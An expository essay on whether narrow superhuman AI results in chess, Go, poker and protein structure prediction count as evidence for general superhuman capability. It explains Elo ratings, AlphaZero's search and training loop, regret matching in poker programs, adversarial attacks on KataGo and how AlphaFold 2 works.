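# Narrow Superhuman AI Results as Evidence for General Superhuman Capability

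## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence systems play chess, Go and poker better than any person. They predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins more accurately than specialists, win programming contests and, since 2026, prove well-posed mathematical statements that mathematicians had left open. Many researchers treat this record as evidence for a future AI that would outdo the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, including work where performance isn't scored, such as running a company or planning a research programme. Other researchers think it is very weak evidence for that. The dispute matters in practice because forecasts of how capable AI will become, and how soon, often rely on this inference from narrow results to general ability.

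### The chess precedent

The inference from narrow to general capability is nearly as old as AI research. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the earliest chess programs, treated chess as a test of general intellect and expected that whoever built a really strong chess machine would have worked out something central about how people think. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

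The chess machine took longer than that to arrive. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by searching enormous numbers of positions on hardware designed for chess and scoring them with rules that people had tuned for chess. It could not play draughts or hold a conversation. The win was disappointing as evidence of general intelligence, because it showed that a machine could play chess very well through fast calculation instead.

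Mitchell calls this mistake the fallacy that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People see a machine do something amazing in one area and assume that the whole field has moved closer to general AI. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of a revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was called a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already criticized this habit as the "first-step fallacy". He borrowed an analogy from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Dreyfus, and later Mitchell, argued that the obstacle to general AI is always common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing it.

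In hindsight, Mitchell's three examples do not support her warning equally well. Today's language models keep very little of Deep Blue's design, but they descend fairly directly from GPT-3, so calling GPT-3 a step now looks reasonable. GPT-3 was also never as narrow as Deep Blue, since it learned from text on almost every subject. The warning therefore applies most strongly to systems that can do only one thing, and it helps to ask what kind of system produced a result before asking what the result shows.

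### Narrow and general, checkable and open-ended

A *narrow system* is built or trained for a single field, as the chess program Stockfish is. A *general-purpose model* is one model, usually a large language model (a network that has learned from very large amounts of text), that people use for many kinds of task. Google's Gemini, for example, drafts essays, writes code and answers questions about history. These labels describe the system, not its results, so a general-purpose model can produce a result as narrow as a chess win, for example by solving a competition problem in mathematics.

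*Superhuman performance* means better results than the best human experts achieve under stated test conditions, such as Stockfish's results in chess. The definition includes the conditions because a time limit or a ban on reference books can change who wins. *General superhuman capability* means performance above the best experts across nearly all cognitive tasks, including open-ended ones. No existing system has it. A hypothetical example is a single system that outperforms the best surgeons at diagnosis, the best diplomats at negotiation and the best physicists at choosing which experiment to run.

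The remaining two terms describe kinds of task. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, has a good legal example of each. Sorting legal requests by area of law is a *checkable task* because it has clear correct answers, so a program can score thousands of attempts quickly and cheaply. Preparing a legal filing is an *open-ended task* because part of the goal is unstated, judging the result is slow and expensive, and reasonable lawyers will disagree about the strategy even after reading the filing.

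Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, and in their view this is very weak evidence about whether it could practise law. Their general claim describes a tendency, and one can accept the definitions without accepting it. Many tasks are also only partly easy to measure. A test suite can check automatically whether software gives the right outputs, but whether the next programmer will be able to understand and extend it is a matter of judgement.

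### Performance and generality as separate scales

Rating AI systems separately on performance and generality makes it clear why a chess engine is not a small general intelligence. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses these two measures to classify progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Performance*, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper places the systems of September 2023 on a grid of the two measures and describes the placements as approximate.

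| Performance level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
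| Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, are both at the top of the performance scale and the narrow end of the generality scale. ChatGPT in 2023 was very broad but not very good at most tasks. A system can reach the top performance level on a narrow task without becoming any more general. A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a handful doesn't raise its general rating.

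Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue one level below superhuman in the grid, even though it beat the world champion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later paper from the same company, cites it as an early case of superhuman performance. The difference is probably not important. Winning one match against the best player is weaker evidence than winning against everyone, every time, but people call both "superhuman". A reader who sees a result described that way therefore needs to know which humans the system beat, by how much and under what rules.

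Two columns are also a crude measure of breadth. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count towards generality and what proportion of them a system must master. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes replacing the single rating with a profile of each system across ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. It would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This tests human-like breadth more than superhuman depth, because a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could still be well short of the best specialists.

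A profile is useful because the systems are so uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which also separates breadth from depth, calls the profile of current systems "jagged" and warns that strengths in one area can compensate for serious weaknesses in another, making a system look more general than it is. By January 2026, general-purpose models had moved well above the bottom row. That month, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) described frontier models as reaching expert level on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. A very high score in one demanding subject is usually a decent sign of a person's ability elsewhere, but it is a much less reliable sign for these systems.

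### How the Elo rating measures a gap

In chess the usual measure of how far one player is ahead of another is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, which rises after results better than the ratings predicted and falls after worse ones. The difference between two numbers predicts a score. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

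$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The expected score is therefore the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. For a lead of 800 points the exponent is −800/400 = −2, and 10 to the power −2 is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player drops roughly one point in a hundred games.

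The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to that table. The two differ slightly for large leads. In the current regulations (FIDE, 2023), the table gives 0.92 for a lead of 400 points, where the formula gives 0.91, and the table treats any lead above 735 points as a certain win.

The best engines have passed that mark. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares the top engine's 2024 rating, 3643, with the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The 761-point gap implies an expected score of 98.8% for the engine. That figure is approximate because Elo ratings are only meaningful within a single pool of players, and the engine was rated against other engines while Carlsen was rated against people. Still, nobody who follows chess doubts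 the direction or rough size of the gap.

Elo also has no upper limit, whereas a percentile among humans stops at 100 and can't distinguish a program slightly better than Carlsen from one that is hundreds of points better. The rating keeps rising as engines beat older engines, so it can record progress long after engines have surpassed the best human players, though it measures only strength at chess.

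### Four conclusions people draw

Two groups have argued about what such results mean, mostly with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity and the internet, with effects that spread over decades. They also hold that AI will rarely be much more capable than people who are using AI. They consider games a misleading guide to other tasks because computers win at chess through speed, and speed is decisive in few real tasks.

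The other camp is the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicted that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of improving itself, and that the resulting models would make most arguments about what AI can't do obsolete.

Much of the argument conflates different conclusions. The most modest is that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopts this as a working assumption because machines have already surpassed people at several tasks, AI systems are becoming more general, and nobody has given a principled reason why progress should stop at human level. Chess engines prove the assumption for chess, but they can't show how far AI could surpass the best people in a field where chance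 plays a large part, such as predicting elections. The two camps disagree most directly about such fields.

Another conclusion is that one method works in many fields. AlphaZero is the usual example, because a single learning procedure produced superhuman players of three different games. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, along with the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. But they say the lesson holds for methods and has never held for building usable products. Even without that objection, AlphaZero's procedure was general but each player it produced was narrow, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with that game's own rules and definition of winning. Getting from a general method to a general system requires either a way to supply rules and a score for everything,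 or some *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks that the training did not include.

Another argument extrapolates from the growing list of superhuman results. AI surpassed humans at chess, then at Go, which is substantially harder for a computer, and then at protein structure prediction, which isn't a game. The DeepMind researchers expect superhuman results on more and more tasks. The strength of this extrapolation depends on which kinds of tasks have been added to the list. If every new one is checkable, the list could grow for years without giving us much evidence about open-ended tasks. One clear superhuman result on an open-ended task would be stronger evidence than several more games.

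The last conclusion is that narrow skill at AI research could produce general skill, because the product of AI research is better AI. This doesn't require skill at games to transfer to the wider world. A system could be mediocre at law and medicine but good enough at designing and training models to help build a successor that was good at both. The AI Futures Project relies mostly on this argument, and expects the process to run first inside the AI companies, which face little regulation and are quick to use their own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to gradually take over more of AI research, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no sudden jump, but replies that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

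Any of these conclusions can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test. The human level might not be a ceiling in any field, yet each field might still need a separate, expensive training effort. The list of fields might stop growing where results can no longer be checked, while AI could still reach general superhuman capability by doing AI research. That route might also fail, if AI research depends on open-ended judgement. An engine's rating of 3643 is excellent evidence that the human level is not a ceiling in chess, but almost no evidence about whether AI can do AI research.

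## Chess, Go and poker: how programs passed the best players

For about twenty years after Deep Blue, the best chess programs still combined fast search with hand-tuned scoring rules, as it had. Go was much harder for this approach. Its board has 361 points, so a program has far more moves to consider at each turn, and nobody managed to write good rules for judging who was ahead.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got round this by having a program learn to judge positions. It first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training makes those that score well more likely. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games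 against top professionals in January 2017.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. It learned entirely by *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it worked. AlphaZero followed within months, using almost the same procedure for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

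### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which makes quick estimates, with a search that looks ahead to check them. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result for the player to move. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are useless.

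The search, called *Monte Carlo tree search*, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move $a$ in a position $s$ it stores the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, the average result of those tries, $Q(s,a)$, and the probability the network gave the move, $P(s,a)$. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest value of

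$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum counts the visits to all the moves $b$ in that position, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. $Q$ is higher for moves that have worked well so far. The rest of the formula is larger for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

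Suppose the constant is 1 and the search has made nine visits, eight to move A and one to move B. Both moves have an average result of 0.1, and the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3. A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3. B's total is 0.1 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.55, so the next simulation tries B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of each move that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose its move according to how often the search had visited each possible move.

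At the end of the game the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess and shogi, 0 for a draw. Every position from the game becomes a training example, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of probabilities that the search gave the moves. The term $(z-v)^2$ penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The middle term penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term, weighted by a small constant $c$, keeps the parameters small so that the network is less likely to memorize its examples. The improved network then guides the next batch of games.

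This works because the search usually plays better than the network that guides it. DeepMind rated the finished program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. The network learns to immediately give an answer that took the search 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search then starts from better guesses. The result $z$ is also essential because it comes from the rules of the game, so it corrects the network when its evaluations are wrong.

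### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits used in the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. By the Elo formula, the two programs' ratings of 5,185 and 4,858 predict a score of about 87%, close to the actual result.

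The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network improved faster at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training and ended up stronger. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some that professionals hadn't known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

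*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports 100-game matches between AlphaZero and a strong program in each of chess, shogi and Go, with one minute per move. The chess and shogi opponents, Stockfish and Elmo, were recent computer world champions. In Go, AlphaZero played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger one trained for 40 days.

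| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish in chess make a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, though the result is often remembered as a rout. Its shogi score corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. Draws are so common in top-level chess that they narrow the differences between players. In another 1,200 chess games against Stockfish that began from twelve popular human openings, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

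AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage was in choosing which positions to examine. This result differs in kind from Deep Blue's, which people could attribute to fast calculation.

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. It ran 5,000 chips to generate the games, so nine hours of chess training was about five years of work for a single chip. The program played 44 million games in that time, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It therefore learned very slowly per game, but the short training time impressed many people. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a 2017 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the result as evidence that AI could gain capability very quickly.

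None of these matches included a human player. AlphaGo Zero was considered superhuman because it beat, by a wide margin, a program that had beaten Lee Sedol. With margins this large the inference is reasonable, but it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which is not true of some Go programs.

### Why poker needed another method

AlphaZero's search works when both players can see the whole board. It fails in poker because players can't see their opponents' cards, and rock-paper-scissors is a simple illustration of the problem.

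Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors secretly chooses first, using a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Against that opponent every choice is worth zero on average, so the program rates playing rock every time as no worse than any other strategy. An opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every round. The value of playing rock depends on how often the player chooses it, and a search that gives each position a fixed value does not account for this.

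Bluffing has the same structure. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player, who holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, bets another $100. If she never bluffs, her opponent should always fold. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who calls wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time. Calling then breaks even, the same as folding, so the opponent cannot exploit her.

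A set of strategies like this is a *Nash equilibrium*: no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors this guarantees only a tie on average, but poker is complicated enough that people make mistakes, and an equilibrium player wins money from those mistakes without having to identify them.

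### One round of regret matching

Programs find approximate equilibria by tracking *regret*, the difference between what another choice would have scored and what the player scored. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who plays rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. Rock's regret is 0.

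*Regret matching* chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If your positive regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, you play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3 in the next round.

Suppose you then play scissors and lose to rock. Rock would have tied, which adds 1 to its regret, and paper would have won, which adds 2. The running totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The probabilities keep changing, but if both players follow the rule for long enough, each player's average strategy approaches the equilibrium of one-third each.

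*Counterfactual regret minimization* applies this idea to every decision in a poker game. The program plays a hand against itself, then goes back to each decision and calculates what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because it has the strategies for both sides. It subtracts the average payoff of its current mix of actions from each action's payoff, adds the difference to that action's regret, and plays another hand.

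### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to go through even once. Brown and Sandholm (2017), at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore built their program Libratus to solve a simplified game first. This game allowed only some bet sizes and grouped similar hands together in the later betting rounds. Libratus used the solution as a blueprint in the early rounds. From the third betting round onwards, it worked out during the hand a more detailed strategy that still fitted the blueprint. Each night it also computed responses to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most often to look for gaps in its strategy.

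The detailed calculation during play mattered a lot. In tests against the previous best poker program, the blueprint alone roughly tied, losing by 8 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand, with a margin of error of 15. The full program won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in this form of poker. The four shared a $200,000 prize pool. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four, which gave them good reason to keep trying. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, a total that Carnegie Mellon University put at about $1.8 million in chips. If the hands are independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.0002. Libratus also beat each of the four individually.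 "Superhuman" here meant that it clearly beat a small group of leading specialists in one form of poker.

Poker with six players is harder in theory. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose, and if players choose strategies from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), illustrate this with a game in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if every player picks a different one, the result usually isn't evenly spaced. Instead of aiming for an equilibrium, they tried to build a program, Pluribus, that would beat strong players in practice. Computing its blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

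They tested Pluribus in two experiments, using a statistical technique that removes much of the luck from the results. In the first, five professionals played against one copy of Pluribus each day, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a pool of thirteen, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Facebook AI, which Brown had joined, translated this into about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

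This is good evidence, but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. The five-professional experiment used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would have given about 0.055, just above the usual threshold. Ferguson's losses alone were not statistically significant. The experiment shows that Pluribus made money from elite players as a group, but luck affected the human players' results too much to measure each person's win rate, so it can't show that Pluribus was better than the best person at the table. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Noam Brown said he "would certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance", which is fair if the word means consistently beating professionals.

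Brown and Sandholm also noted that AI systems had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat those systems with more experience against them. They suggested this was because the training methods didn't guarantee an equilibrium strategy. AlphaZero's method, as researchers run it in practice, doesn't guarantee one either.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

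KataGo is a free Go program trained with an improved version of AlphaZero's method, and it is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for a move in any position, but had no access to the network's parameters.

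The adversary's first successful strategy was to get KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rule that KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games this way. The researchers then forbade KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained the adversary again.

This time the adversary found a real weakness in how KataGo evaluates the board. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. In a typical game, it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

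The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations per move), a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put all players in a single order.

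Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games. He then won, without computer help, more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy, and other players have since used it against several strong Go programs.

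I think KataGo was superhuman against the opponents people normally have, but that its results didn't show it had learned what a group of stones is the way a person does. Still, enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 without finding the weakness, and finding it took a training run with about 14% of KataGo's own computing budget. Nobody can look for a human champion's blind spots by playing millions of games against him while he learns nothing from them, though a human player who has seen the trick once can avoid it.

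### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence with more training, and two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three.

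| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | gives away two stones to set a trap | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained in the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
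| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone attack it is KataGo that gives the stones away, for no good reason, and the adversary that profits.

Each trained defender did beat the attacks it had already met, and the nine-round version limited the separately trained adversary to a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, adds that new attacks on the two retrained systems took more computing than attacks on the original. But attackers still needed much less computing than defenders. The separately trained adversary used under 5% of the computing that had gone into its victim.

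The vision transformer result rules out the type of network as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see a strategy that none of them would try. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of opponents.

Wang and colleagues list counterfactual regret minimization as a method that might be more robust. Poker programs aren't necessarily robust, though. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that self-play agents in small poker games and other games did much worse when an attacker removed some of their legal actions at important moments. That attack is less worrying than the one on KataGo, because a real poker opponent can't remove a player's option to raise.

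### What the designers supplied

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started without human games, but Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they did supply, most importantly a perfect copy of the rules. The programs used it to work out which position follows each move, to know when a game was over, and to score the result. They could therefore play as many games as the hardware allowed, and every game ended with a correct score. The designers also matched the network to the shape of the board, capped the length of games, and, in AlphaGo Zero, used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected.

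Libratus and Pluribus also had exact rules and payoffs, and could replay any hand with a different decision. Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus's techniques as free of expert knowledge, although they based most of its bet sizes on those of earlier poker programs. None of these programs had to work out its goal or learn the effects of its actions by trial in the real world, and few tasks outside games specify so much in advance.

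### Engines and general-purpose models in 2026

Most of these results are now between seven and eleven years old, and the best specialized programs are still far ahead of people. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, the two leading chess engines. Leela is open source and follows AlphaZero's design. Stockfish now also uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but keeps much of its traditional search.

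General-purpose models are much weaker at chess, though they have improved quickly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user. That average user's rating is 611, while Magnus Carlsen's rating on the site was 2,839. *Game Arena* (2026) ran matches between ten leading models as of February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were far ahead of the others, and most of the gap opened after the first moves. This makes sense if models know standard openings from text but have to work out unfamiliar positions themselves.

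By October 2026 the best general-purpose models were playing respectable chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) compared them with Queen, a language model trained specifically for chess. Queen reached 2,697 on the scale of the website Lichess, and the paper's expected scores imply ratings of about 2,070 for OpenAI's Sol and about 2,200 for Google's Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, so these figures are rough. Ratings from Lichess, chess.com and engine lists also come from different pools, so they are only loosely comparable. Even so, general-purpose models still play far worse than a free chess engine.

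Queen's developers repeatedly used search to find better moves and trained the model to reproduce them, which raised its rating from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a similar rating, about 2,630, for a version of the Llama language model trained on chess data. Both systems are narrow because their chess strength comes from chess training, even though they use the same underlying design as general-purpose models.

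Researchers still test language models on the basics of Go. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) presents positions that test whether a language-based player understands elementary ideas such as *atari*, the threat to capture a group on the next move. The correct answers come from the Go program KataGo.

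## Protein structure: learning from fifty years of laboratory data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of which living things use 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Researchers can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is slow. Laboratories use X-rays, electron microscopes or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for about fifty years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely managed it in 2020.

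Predicting protein structure differs from playing chess or Go because nobody can give a computer rules that produce correct answers. Physics governs folding, but simulating it takes too much computing even for proteins of moderate size, and the physical models aren't accurate enough. A program therefore can't learn by self-play, because it can't try a shape, find out at once whether it was right and try again.

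The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a public archive in which laboratories have deposited measured structures since the early 1970s. It now holds structures for about 130,000 unique proteins. At $100,000 each, measuring them would cost about $13 billion. The archive made predictions checkable, since a program can compare a predicted shape with the measured one in seconds.

The field also had a fair test, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't published, so nobody can train on the answers. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, CASP proteins are harder to predict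 on average than a random new structure from the PDB.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. AlphaFold starts by searching databases for sequences related to the target protein, including some collected from soil and seawater. It lines them up in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. If the PDB contains structures of similar proteins, AlphaFold can use those too.

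The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75, and the attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 20 negative will probably damage the protein unless position 75 becomes positive. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions will therefore tend to change together. This pattern, called *co-evolution*, suggests that the positions are close in space even though they are far apart on the chain.

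AlphaFold keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks. Each block uses the alignment to improve the pair table, and the pair table to improve its reading of the alignment. The blocks also push the pair table towards geometric consistency by adjusting each pair's entry using the other two sides of the triangles that contain it. For example, if A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

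Next, a *structure module* turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, puts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them in several rounds. The chain can break during these rounds, because keeping it intact would make it hard to correct one part without disturbing the others. The whole network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process, for four passes in total. For some proteins it reaches the final shape within a few blocks of the first pass, but for a small coronavirus protein called ORF8, it was still rearranging large parts of the structure after many blocks.

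AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, along with its predicted coordinates. Jumper and colleagues checked the score on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy.

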